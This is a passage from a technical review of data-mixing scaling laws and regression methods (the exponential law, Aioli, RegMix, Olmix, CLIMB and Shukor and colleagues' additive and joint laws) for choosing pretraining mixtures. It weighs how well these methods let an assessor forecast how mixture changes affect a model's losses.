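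They therefore chain three laws together. For each mixture, they train small models of several sizes for a fraction of the intended number of steps. They fit a power law to each model's loss over time and extend it to the full number of steps. They then fit a second power law to those predicted losses across model sizes and extend it to the size of the target model. Finally, they fit the mixing law to the target model's predicted losses on all the mixtures.

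They checked the first two links separately. Predicting the loss of 70-million-parameter models at 100,000 steps from their first 30,000 gave an average error of 0.02. Predicting the loss of 410-million-parameter models from smaller ones gave an error of only 0.003, but the largest of the smaller models had 305 million parameters, so this was a short extrapolation. They also accurately predicted the loss of a 7.25-billion-parameter model from models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

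### The RedPajama experiment

Ye and colleagues tested the whole chain on RedPajama, a public training set with seven domains, and chose a mixture to minimise the loss on the Pile's validation text. Their proxies had 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. The target had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. To choose the mixtures for the proxies, the researchers trained the smallest model on 40 mixtures and kept the 20 whose results best predicted the losses on all 40.

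| Domain | RedPajama default | DoReMi | DoGE, aimed at the Pile | Data mixing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 67.0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 15.0% | 11.4% | 29.3% | 25.0% |
| arXiv | 2.5% | 4.2% | 12.1% | 25.0% |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Books | 4.5% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 23.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

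The law's mixture cut web text from the default 82 percent to 37.5 percent and multiplied arXiv's share by ten. The target model trained on it reached the default model's final loss after 73 percent of the steps. Ye and colleagues extrapolated the default model's loss curve and estimate that the default model would need 48 percent more steps to match the target model's final loss. The law's mixture also gave a lower loss than those from DoReMi and DoGE, though the differences among all of these mixtures seem to be less than about 0.1.

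An error of 0.02 in one link of the chain is too large to ignore when the differences are that size. Ye and colleagues report no average error for their forecasts of the 1-billion-parameter models. They note that the predicted losses were lower than the actual ones and attribute this to the laws for training steps and model size. The forecasts ranked the default and optimised mixtures correctly, but two mixtures are too few to show whether the bias is the same for all mixtures and would cancel when an assessor compares them.

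Training four proxy models on each of 20 mixtures also took 5.7 times as much compute as the target run, calculated from Ye and colleagues' compute formula and the models' nominal sizes. They expect the method to take between a fiftieth and a fifth of the target run's compute in practice, assuming the laws for steps and size hold when extrapolated by a factor of 100 to 1,000. DoReMi's two small models needed 8 percent of the compute of its target run.

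### Aioli: several methods in one framework

In November 2024, eight months after Ye and colleagues first posted their law, Chen and colleagues published *Aioli*. They showed that several mixing methods amount to the same kind of calculation. Each contains a formula, stated or implied, for how the shares affect the losses, along with a way to set its coefficients and a procedure for finding the best shares. The exponential law covers a whole training run, and its coefficients come from completed runs. DoReMi, DoGE and an earlier method called Skill-It adjust the shares during training, and they behave as if the loss changed linearly with the shares over each short stretch s:

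$$L_i^{(s+1)} = L_i^{(s)} - \sum_j A_{ij}^{(s)}\, p_j^{(s)}$$

Here p_j is the share of domain j during the stretch, and A_ij is the amount by which training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. The methods differ in how they obtain A. Skill-It trains a model on each domain alone and records how the loss on every domain changes. DoGE uses the alignment of gradients. DoReMi uses each domain's excess loss and in effect sets all cross-domain entries to zero.

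Chen and colleagues compared the methods on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six groups of its domains and allowed each method up to ten extra full-length runs to find its mixture. The baseline gives every domain an equal share and needs no extra runs. The table shows the baseline's average perplexity and each method's difference from it, so a negative number is an improvement.

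| Domains | Equal shares | Data mixing law | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | −0.11 | +0.55 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| arXiv, Books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.23 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +0.24 | −0.20 | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
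| All seven | 26.4 | +1.64 | −0.18 | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.24 |

None of the four existing methods beat equal shares every time. The exponential law beat them in four groups out of six, and DoGE in only one. Equal shares are probably a strong baseline here, since the test gives every domain equal weight. The runs were also very short, at about 80 million tokens for the small groups and 655 million for all seven domains, whereas Ye and colleagues trained even their smallest proxies on 30 billion.

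They conclude that the methods that adjust shares during training use a sound linear formula with the wrong coefficients. They saved a model partway through training, continued training from that point for 100 steps on each of many mixtures, and estimated A from the resulting losses. The closer a method's coefficients were to these estimates, the more it tended to improve on equal shares, although the similarity accounted for only about half of the variation in improvement.

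Ignoring how domains affect each other can give the larger share to the wrong one, as happened with GitHub and C4. At one point in training, C4 data was helping the model on GitHub (an entry of 0.027), while GitHub data was slightly harming it on C4 (−0.010). When both effects are counted, C4 should get the larger share. DoReMi treats these cross-domain entries as zero, which gives GitHub the larger share instead. Its mixture for this pair was 5.3 points worse than equal shares.

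Aioli, Chen and colleagues' method, estimates A during the main run. It uses a small part of each stretch of training for alternating bursts, each dominated by one domain. It records how every domain's loss changes after each burst, solves for A, and adjusts the shares for the rest of the stretch. Aioli beat equal shares in all six groups without any extra runs, but the gains were small. They averaged 0.27 perplexity points, or between 0.5 and 1.2 percent of the baseline's perplexity. In the three groups where the exponential law did best, it did better than Aioli.

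### Whether the form or the fitting is at fault

Chen and colleagues' finding that the coefficients were bad does not apply to the exponential law. They left the law out of that test because its coefficients come from complete training runs and can be wrong only through estimation error. When they fitted the law to all the mixtures in their sweeps, it accounted for 99.1 percent of the variation in loss on average. Fitting existing runs is easier than predicting new ones, but such a close fit would be unlikely if the formula were badly wrong.

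The results for the group with all seven domains suggest that the problem was fitting the law to too few mixtures. When fitted to 40 mixtures, the law accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation. In the comparison of methods, it was fitted to at most ten, although the formula has nine coefficients per domain, and the mixture it recommended was 1.6 points worse than equal shares. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the limited budget caused the problem, and expect that more runs would eventually correct it.

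Shortening the runs did more damage. Chen and colleagues also gave each method half the compute of one full run to find its mixture, then used that mixture for the full run. On the seven domains, the exponential law's mixture gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. Ye and colleagues would first have extrapolated each short run's loss to the full length, so this result is evidence against using the exponential law without the other two laws, not against using all three together. When Aioli adjusted the law's mixture during training, perplexity fell to 25.7.

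The exponential form itself also fails in one case. On mixtures of Books and C4, the loss on Books fell as its share grew but rose past a certain point, so the model was best at books when part of its training data came from web pages. The exponential law cannot fit both the fall and the rise, and it accounted for only 56 percent of the variation. Chen and colleagues point out that this hardly affects the choice of mixture. The loss rises only at lopsided mixtures that a developer would avoid anyway. The law recommended 17.6 percent Books, and the best mixture they found by direct search had 20 percent.

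An assessor has less reason to be reassured, because the assessor wants the loss on one domain, and the law could be wrong even about whether that loss rises or falls. The seven-coefficient formula that Ye and colleagues did not adopt can predict a loss that reverses direction as the proportions change, and so can their version with hidden domains. An assessor could fit one of these alongside the simple law and distrust the forecast wherever the two disagree.

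### Later tests and replacements

Most later comparisons test the mixture the law recommends. *BiMix* reports that a 1-billion-parameter model took 160,000 steps to match the default mixture's loss when trained on Ye and colleagues' mixture, and 80,000 steps when trained on *BiMix*'s mixture. On downstream tasks, Ye and colleagues' mixture did about as well as the default.

*Chameleon* (2025) tried Ye and colleagues' published shares on a model with 684 million parameters, trained on SlimPajama. Perplexity was lower than with *Chameleon*'s own mixture on arXiv (7.6 against 8.3) and GitHub (4.0 against 4.2), but higher on books (45.1 against 39.2) and CommonCrawl (44.2 against 40.1). *Chameleon* acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because Ye and colleagues had chosen their shares to suit the Pile. The results mostly match the proportions in their mixture, which gave arXiv and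 GitHub large shares and cut CommonCrawl to an eighth of the data.

Neither test measures how accurately the law predicts the loss on an arbitrary mixture. A law that predicts most losses well can still lead to a poor choice of mixture because of a small error near the minimum. A good choice can also come from a law that predicts losses poorly, as with Books and C4.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a formula from theory to replace the exponential. It assumes that domains share basic skills but differ in specialised ones, and that they compete for a model's limited capacity. The formula has fewer coefficients than earlier laws. In all four experimental settings, the mixtures chosen with it gave lower perplexity than those from the exponential law and three other methods. If competition for capacity causes the harm between domains, a coefficient measured on a 70-million-parameter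 proxy might overstate the harm in a much larger model.

Other work tries to reduce the number of training runs needed. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) criticises the exponential law for needing extra runs to reach larger models, and proposes a law that accounts for model size. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two methods, MixMin and MDE, that train one model per domain and use a weighted average of those models' predictions to approximate a model trained on a mixture. This avoids a separate run for every mixture, but the approximation holds only under idealised conditions.

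Choosing the proxies' mixtures more carefully could also make the existing law more accurate. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) uses the statistical theory of experiments on blends, in which the ingredients must add up to a fixed total, to choose the mixtures that most improve the prediction. An assessor with a dozen runs could concentrate them around the developer's old and new mixtures instead of spreading them over the whole range.

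All of these formulas describe a mixture that stays fixed throughout training. *RegMix-D* also handles mixtures that change, by training a regression model on the proxy models' entire loss curves. The regression model predicts the next loss from the current step, mixture and loss, and repeating this prediction forecasts the loss over a schedule of changing mixtures.

Repetition is a harder problem for the exponential law, which depends only on each domain's share and not on how often the model sees the same text. In their three-domain and RedPajama experiments, Ye and colleagues excluded mixtures that would use up any domain's tokens, so those experiments did not test repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that a formula that ignores repetition can fit reasonably well within the range of its training runs but still fail when a domain is repeated many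 times. A developer would have to repeat a domain such as a small, specialised biology collection to double its share.

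## RegMix: predicting from hundreds of very small models

Ye and colleagues chose a formula and then trained a few dozen models to fit it. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of much smaller models and used general-purpose regression to find whatever pattern linked the mixture to the result. They also took on an easier task, predicting which mixture would give the large model the lowest loss rather than what that loss would be.

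### The procedure

Liu and colleagues used 17 of the Pile's 22 domains, leaving out those with copyright problems. They drew 512 random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate proportions that sum to 1. They centred the distribution on each domain's share of the available tokens, so large domains usually got large shares. They varied its spread, so some mixtures were close to the natural proportions and others came mostly from a few domains. They trained one model per mixture, each with about 1 million parameters, for 1 billion tokens.

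They then measured one number for each small model, which in the main experiment was its loss on held-out web text from Pile-CC, and fitted a regression from the 17 shares to that number. They tried two kinds. Linear regression gives each domain a fixed effect per percentage point:

$$y = \omega_0 + \omega_1 x_1 + \dots + \omega_{17} x_{17}$$

Here x_i is the share of domain i and ω_i is its effect. The other kind, LightGBM, builds many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the mixtures with yes-or-no questions, such as whether web text exceeds 40 percent, and the prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs. Trees can represent diminishing returns and interactions between domains without a formula chosen in advance.

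Liu and colleagues used the regression to predict the loss for a million new mixtures, which takes less than ten seconds of processor time. They then averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted losses and trained the target model on the average. Averaging reduces the risk of choosing a mixture that ranks first only because the regression underestimated its loss.

### Rank invariance

A model with 1 million parameters has a much higher loss than one with 1 billion, so the predicted losses are wrong for the target. The method relies on the hypothesis of rank invariance, which holds that the order of mixtures from best to worst is the same for small and large models and for short and long training runs. Four invented mixtures show how the order can be right when every predicted loss is wrong:

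| Mixture | Loss predicted from small models | Actual loss of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.10 | 2.51 |
| B | 4.20 | 2.54 |
| C | 4.40 | 2.70 |
| D | 4.80 | 2.72 |

Every prediction is too high by more than 1.5, but a developer who picks mixture A has still picked the best one. An assessor estimating the change in loss between C and D would be badly misled, because the predicted gap between them is the largest in the table and the actual gap is the smallest.

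The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of mixtures and d is the difference between a mixture's two ranks. For the four mixtures above, ρ is 1. If C and D had swapped places in the large model's ranking, ρ would be 0.8.

Liu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained for 25 billion tokens on a mixture that was not used to fit the regression. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the trees and 0.88 for linear regression. On new mixtures at the original size of 1 million parameters, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.90, so the predicted rankings were almost as accurate for models a thousand times larger and trained 25 times longer. Training more proxies also worked better than training them longer. A regression fitted to 512 models trained on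 0.2 billion tokens each ranked mixtures more accurately than one fitted to 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

A correlation of 0.97 still allows many small errors. By the formula, the typical mixture among the 64 was about four places from its predicted rank. The mixtures' shares of web text also ranged from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. Ranking such mixtures by their loss on web text is much easier than ranking two that contain 3 and 6 percent biology. This may be why Ye and colleagues, who looked for an exact match, found the order much less stable. Liu and colleagues did not test rank invariance above 1 billion parameters, because training 64 models with 3 billion parameters would have taken 3.2 trillion tokens in total.

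### How small a proxy can be

*Olmix* describes the mixing method that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used for its open Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Ai2 team examined RegMix's public code and found that its "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters. In the team's own tests, proxies with 15 million or more parameters had a correlation of about 0.9 with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures, while proxies with 1 million had a correlation of only 0.73. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict RegMix's results.

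The discrepancy probably comes from how parameters were counted. Liu and colleagues left out the embedding table, which stores 256 numbers for each of the 50,432 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 13 million parameters in total.

Liu and colleagues estimate that the 512 small runs took about 2 percent of the compute of one target run, and about a tenth of what DoReMi needs. Their estimate seems to leave out the final layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for each token and is as large as the embedding table. The real saving is therefore probably smaller.

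### Task scores and the value of web text

Across the 64 large models, the mixture strongly affected scores on some tasks and barely affected them on others. Scores ranged from 18.9 to 33.5 percent on LAMBADA and from 33.0 to 43.4 percent on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), but only from 32.4 to 33.9 percent on Social IQA (questions about social situations).

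The loss on Pile-CC correlated most strongly with these scores on most tasks, and for HellaSwag the correlation was close to 1. Liu and colleagues had expected the loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide. They suggest that web text works well because it covers so many subjects. They therefore chose a mixture to minimise the loss on Pile-CC and compared it with three others. The last column gives averages over five runs on a separate set of tasks, using a different testing program.

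| Mixture | Share of Pile-CC | Average score, 14 tasks | Average score, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile's own mixture | 14.2% | 45.1 | 39.5 |
| DoReMi | 74.3% | 46.8 | 41.1 |
| Pile-CC alone | 100% | 46.8 | 41.2 |
| RegMix | 87.0% | 47.3 | 41.5 |

RegMix clearly beat the Pile's own mixture, and with models of 7 billion parameters it still did better on most tasks. It led DoReMi by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 0.4 on the other. Training on web text alone, which requires no search for a mixture, did about as well as DoReMi. The comparison with DoReMi may be unfair, because Liu and colleagues rescaled its published weights to fit their 17 domains and used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the size at which Albalak and colleagues had found no benefit from those weights.

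RegMix's mixture contained almost no code and only 0.3 percent PubMed Central. Code and medical papers may still be useful, because the regression's target was the loss on web text and few of the tasks depended on specialist knowledge. The models were also too weak for harder tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects, the models trained on the four mixtures all scored between 28.5 and 28.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

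An assessor also can't assume that more science text brings higher science scores. One of the 64 models, with about 65 percent of its training text from biomedical sources, had the lowest score on SciQ, a test of science questions, at 76.7 percent. Another, with 53 percent from the same sources, scored 81.4 percent. Both had very little web text, so the lack of it alone doesn't explain the difference.

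Liu and colleagues plotted each domain's loss against its share of the mixture and found a simple relation for mathematics but not for most other domains. They present this as a weakness of data mixing laws. But Ye and colleagues' law uses the whole mixture, so the plots are evidence only against forecasts that rely on one domain's share.

### Choosing topics for a test

A developer can use the same procedure to improve a model on a chosen subject, by replacing the loss on web text with a measure of performance on that subject. The domains have to be fine enough to separate subjects, and web crawls don't come with such labels. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. They applied RegMix to each set of domains, using 512 proxies of 50 million parameters each. The target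 was the proxies' loss on the correct answers to MMLU or HellaSwag questions. This loss can fall even when a model is too small to choose the right answer.

The two tests called for very different mixtures:

| Domain | Share of the crawl | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
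| Politics | 7.9% | 9.6% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorials (format) | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |

Wettig and colleagues capped each domain at 6.5 times its natural share to avoid running out of text. Science and technology reached 6.4 times in the MMLU mixture, so its share would probably have been even higher without the cap.

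They tested the mixtures on models with 1 billion parameters. A model trained on the crawl's natural proportions scored 30.3 percent on MMLU and 57.5 percent on HellaSwag. The topic mixture chosen for MMLU gave 32.3 and 52.7 percent, and the one chosen for HellaSwag gave 30.1 and 60.1 percent, so each mixture raised the score it was chosen for and lowered the other. The MMLU mixture raised MMLU by only 2 points, but it raised ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions that wasn't used to choose the mixture, by 8 points, so MMLU scores alone would not have shown most of the improvement in science.

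Wettig and colleagues tested the regression on 50 held-out mixtures, with domains defined by topic. Its predictions for small models had a rank correlation of 0.89 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for Ye and colleagues' law. Wettig and colleagues warn that the recommended proportions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

Wettig and colleagues also found that a developer can change the topic proportions unintentionally. FineWeb-Edu is a filter that rates web pages for educational value. Keeping only its top-rated pages raised science and technology from 4.1 to 15.8 percent of the training text, and health from 6.5 to 14.3 percent. When they matched the filtered data's proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within them, they obtained 84 percent of the filter's average gain across the tests. A developer who lists domains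 only by source would report the same share of web text before and after filtering, even though the share of science and technology had almost quadrupled.

### CLIMB: clusters and repeated search

In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia defined domains by clustering documents by meaning. They used a model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents with similar meanings. They grouped the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, discarded the low-quality clusters, which left 240, and merged these into about 20 domains (the paper gives both 16 and 21). The domains have no names, so somebody has to read samples from each one to find out what it contains.

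They also spread the search over three rounds. In the first, they trained proxies on 64 random mixtures and fitted a tree regression to the results. In the second, they trained 32 more on mixtures drawn from those the regression ranked highest, and refitted the regression to all 96 results. The third round added 16 more. RegMix corresponds to a single round of this search. The extra rounds use more of the budget on promising mixtures, where the regression needs to be most accurate.

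The models in these experiments had already been trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the mixtures applied only to a further 40 billion. With proxies of 350 million parameters and a target model of about 1 billion, CLIMB averaged 60.4 percent on six reasoning tests, compared with 59.4 for RegMix, 59.2 for DoReMi and 57.9 for a random mixture. Using a proxy of only 62 million parameters lowered CLIMB's score to 60.1.

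Diao and colleagues targeted individual subjects by running the search separately for MMLU's social sciences, humanities and STEM questions. In the social sciences, the larger model scored 40.2 percent with the mixture from the first round and 41.8 percent with the mixture from the third. They reported a 5 percent gain over a random mixture. But much of the benefit did not depend on the regression. When they tried random mixtures on the full-size model with the same total compute, the best one scored about 40.7 percent.

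The gain in social sciences shows that a developer can use about a hundred small runs to improve a model on a broad group of subjects, but it is weaker evidence that this would work for a narrow, difficult skill. On STEM questions, a 350-million-parameter model reached only 28.7 percent after all three rounds. A score that close to chance gives a regression little to learn from, and a test of virology troubleshooting would probably give it even less.

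### Limited data and changing domains in Olmo 3

RegMix assumes that a developer has unlimited text in every domain, so it can recommend a share that the target model could reach only by heavy repetition. *Olmix* deals with this by adding a limit to the search for the best mixture:

$$p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

Here p_j is the share of domain j, N_j is the number of tokens available in it, R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the largest number of passes the developer will accept. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of biology, plans to train on 1 trillion tokens, and accepts four passes, which is about where Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition starts to hurt. Biology can then make up at most 4 percent of the mixture. To reach 6 percent, the developer must find another 5 billion tokens or accept six passes.

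The limit works best when applied only in the final search. When the Ai2 team also applied it to the proxies' mixtures, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model did worse, probably because the proxies then covered a narrower range. Relaxing the limit also changed the recommended mixture considerably. The share of web pages about software development rose and that of literature fell, apparently because literature had been filling space that the limit kept more useful domains from filling.

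*Olmix* uses a version of Ye and colleagues' exponential law instead of trees, and fits it separately to the loss on correct answers for each of 52 tasks. This gave better results than a single fit to the average over all tasks. Whether trees or the exponential law works better seems to depend on the number of proxy runs. On 24 domains, the exponential law predicted best with 75 or more runs, while the trees still needed more than 118. Wettig and colleagues had 512 runs, which may be why trees did better for them.

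The number of proxies the exponential law needed grew only in proportion to the number of domains. The recommended minimum for m domains is 3(m + 1), or 75 runs for 24 domains and 24 for seven. In *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues used at most ten runs for seven domains, so this recommendation supports their suspicion that the law needed more.

Even a good fit could not identify the exact optimum. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the mixture with the lowest predicted loss did worse than one the team had deliberately shifted towards the natural proportions. The fits are least reliable at the extreme, where the search is most likely to select a mixture because its predicted loss is too low.

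Developers also change the domains while preparing a model, by adding, removing or cleaning sources and splitting them into topics. Repeating the whole procedure each time would take a lot of compute. The Ai2 team instead freezes the relative shares of the unchanged domains and treats them as one domain. If a developer has 24 web topics and adds a collection of biology papers, the search sets only two shares, one for the papers and one for all the web topics together. By the rule above, this takes nine proxies, compared with 78 for starting again with all 25 domains.

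In a test with five successive updates that ended with 64 domains, this method achieved 95 percent of the improvement from full recalculation with 74 percent fewer proxy runs. It works less well when the frozen and changed domains affect the same tasks. For example, the biology papers might duplicate much of what the model learns from web pages about health, which would lower the best share for those pages. A variant that also recalculates some of the unchanged domains reached 98 percent of the improvement but saved fewer runs.

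*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 used three rounds of this procedure for the models' main training data. The rounds set the proportions of the sources, of the topics within web pages and PDF documents, and of the programming languages within the code. The team set the proportions of the PDF topics last, keeping the earlier choices fixed, because it finished preparing those documents well after the other sources.

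With frozen proportions, an assessor would also know what any added biology papers replaced, because they displace the same fraction of every frozen domain. If the new papers make up 3 percent of the mixture, each frozen domain's share falls to 97 percent of its previous value.

### What an assessor could do with a developer's regression

An assessor who received the fitted regression could enter the old and new mixtures and see whether it predicts an improvement on its target. For small models, the regression would also estimate the size of the change. If the developer had fitted each task separately, as Ai2 did, the assessor could see which tasks should benefit most. Rank invariance is a reason to expect the large model to change in the same direction, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

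Tree regressions are poorly suited to predicting the effects of small changes. Their prediction stays constant until a share crosses a threshold, so they might predict either no effect or a sudden jump from raising biology from 3 to 6 percent. A linear or exponential fit at least predicts a gradual change. CLIMB's regression may also be inaccurate for a developer's old mixture if that mixture was mediocre, because most of CLIMB's later runs are close to the best mixtures.

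The proxies' mixtures may also provide little evidence about a rare domain, because a Dirichlet distribution centred on the natural proportions usually gives a small domain a share close to zero. In most of the 64 mixtures that Liu and colleagues tested on large models, the share of PhilPapers, a small collection of philosophy papers, rounds to zero. They call it surprising that, in their linear regression, these papers help the model on every other domain, but that estimate must depend on relatively few runs with a substantial share of philosophy. Before relying on a domain's coefficient, an assessor should check how many proxies had a substantial share of that domain.

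The developer's choice of target is the easiest of these problems to fix, if the assessor can get the proxy models as well as the regression. The assessor could measure all 512 models' losses on a private set of virology protocols and fit a new regression using the same mixtures, without training any more models. The protocols would not need to match one of the developer's domains. When Liu and colleagues removed Pile-CC from the training data and predicted the loss on it from the other 16 domains, the rank correlation for models of 1 million parameters was still 0.95.

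## Scaling laws with the mixture built in

RegMix only ranks mixtures for a large model. Predicting how much a different mixture would change the model's loss requires a formula that includes the mixture, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Shukor and colleagues built two such formulas by letting the constants of the standard scaling law depend on the mixture.

### The additive and joint laws

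The simpler formula is the additive law:

$$L = E + M(h) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad M(h) = \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}}$$

L is the loss on one target domain, and h_i is training domain i's share of the training data. C_i and γ_i describe how much domain i helps with the target and how that help grows with its share. The other symbols mean the same as in the standard law. The developer fits separate constants for each target, which need not be one of the training domains.

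In this law the mixture has its own term, M(h), so changing the mixture changes the loss by the same amount at every model size and training length, and the best mixture is the same at every scale. If the law holds, an assessor could estimate the change in a large model's loss by comparing just two small models, one trained on the old mixture and one on the new.

The joint law has the same mixture term, but the numerators of the other two terms also depend on the mixture:

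$$L = E + M(h) + \frac{A^h}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B^h}{D^{\beta}}$$

$$A^h = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i^A h_i\right)^{\gamma^A}, \qquad B^h = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i^B h_i\right)^{\gamma^B}$$

Under the joint law, extra parameters or tokens help some mixtures more than others, so the best mixture can change with scale. With seven domains, this law has 33 constants per target, compared with 19 for the additive law.

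The joint law also allows a small experiment to give the wrong sign. Suppose a new mixture lowers the mixture term by 0.02 but raises B by 5 percent, and take the standard law's published values for B and β. With model size fixed and A unchanged, the loss changes as follows:

| Training tokens | Change in mixture term | Change in data term | Total change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | −0.020 | +0.027 | +0.007 |
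| 200 billion | −0.020 | +0.014 | −0.006 |
| 2 trillion | −0.020 | +0.007 | −0.013 |

The new mixture looks slightly worse in the short run but is better in the long run. An assessor using the additive law would predict that the large model becomes slightly less able, when it in fact improves.

Both laws can also bend much more sharply near zero than the exponential law. If γ is below 1, the first small amount of a domain has a very large effect. In an invented example with two domains, biology (C = 3) and web text (C = 1), and γ = 0.5 for both, raising biology's share from 0 to 3 percent lowers the mixture term for biology by 0.34. Raising it from 3 to 6 percent lowers the term by only 0.08. This fits Hernandez and colleagues' finding that a trace of Python had a large effect. But Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws to mixtures in which every domain had at least about 10 percent, so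 a forecast at 3 percent extrapolates beyond their measurements.

### Forecasts for larger models

Shukor and colleagues fitted the laws to small models, then used them to predict the losses of larger models trained for longer on mixtures not used in the fit. They did this for language models on the seven domains of SlimPajama and for multimodal models on text, captioned images, and documents that interleave text and images. They also ran a version for vision models.

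| | Language | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Models used for fitting | 412M, 834M, 1.1B, 1.4B | 106M, 275M, 616M, 932M |
| Training tokens | 4–46 billion | 20–100 billion |
| Mixtures at each size | 20–60 | 30–34 |
| Models used for testing | 3B | 2.3B and 8B |
| Training tokens | 20–100 billion | 100–160 billion |
| Mixtures tested | 4 | 8 at 2.3B, 4 at 8B |

They measured accuracy by mean relative error, the average gap between the predicted and actual loss as a percentage of the actual loss.

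| Target domain | Test model | Error, additive law | Error, joint law |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 3B language | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 3B language | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 | 3B language | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub | 3B language | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| CommonCrawl | 3B language | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Stack Exchange | 3B language | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 3B language | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Text | 8B multimodal | 0.51% | 0.32% |
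| Images with captions | 8B multimodal | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| Interleaved documents | 8B multimodal | 0.58% | 0.45% |

At a loss of about 2, a 1 percent error is 0.02, and the additive law's error on Wikipedia is about 0.09. Under the standard law, doubling Chinchilla's training tokens would have lowered its loss by only 0.03. So the forecasts for general web text are accurate enough to detect a modest change, but those for Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub may not be, and an assessor is more likely to care about these specialised domains.

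These are errors in the loss itself, however, and any error shared by two mixtures would largely cancel when an assessor compares them. The averages don't show how much of the error is shared.

The results also don't settle which law is better. For language, the additive law was more accurate on five of the seven domains, but the joint law had a slightly lower average error (1.30 against 1.39 percent) because it did much better on Wikipedia. In a separate experiment on four domains of the Pile, with a test model of 1.3 billion parameters, the joint law was more accurate on all four. Letting the exponents α and β also depend on the mixture lowered the average error for language to 1.21 percent but raised it slightly for multimodal models.

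The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and most of these runs kept it constant. A constant rate lets researchers record losses for many values of D in a single run, but developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training. When Shukor and colleagues repeated the Pile experiment with a decreasing rate, the average error at 1.3 billion parameters was 0.76 percent for the additive law and 0.54 percent for the joint law, so the result doesn't seem to depend on keeping the rate constant.

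The 160 small language-model runs together took about four times as much compute as training one 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens. A developer could manage with far fewer, because the prediction error stopped falling after about ten mixtures when there were three or four domains, and after about 20 when there were six or eight. At a fixed size of 200 million parameters, with 25 mixtures for fitting, the additive law's errors on unseen mixtures were between 0.12 and 0.19 percent for the four domains tested, compared with 0.21 to 0.44 percent for the exponential law and around 1 percent for a linear regression like RegMix's.

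Shukor and colleagues also trained four language models with 7 billion parameters, but only to test mixtures chosen using the fitted laws. They trained these models with a decreasing learning rate, so the laws could not be used to forecast their losses. One mixture was chosen to minimise the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset that developers use in later training, which was not one of the pretraining domains. The model trained on it scored 37 percent on MMLU. Models trained on equal shares and on SlimPajama's own proportions scored 30 and 25 percent, the latter no better than guessing. The optimal mixture calculated for OpenHermes contained no Wikipedia, and the team set its share to 1 percent by hand.

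### BiMix: a domain's own share and the length of training

*BiMix*, by a team at Alibaba, has a simpler law with no variable for model size. It relates the loss on a domain to only two quantities, the domain's own share r and the number of training steps s:

$$L = \frac{A}{r^{\alpha}}\left(\frac{B}{s^{\beta}} + C\right)$$

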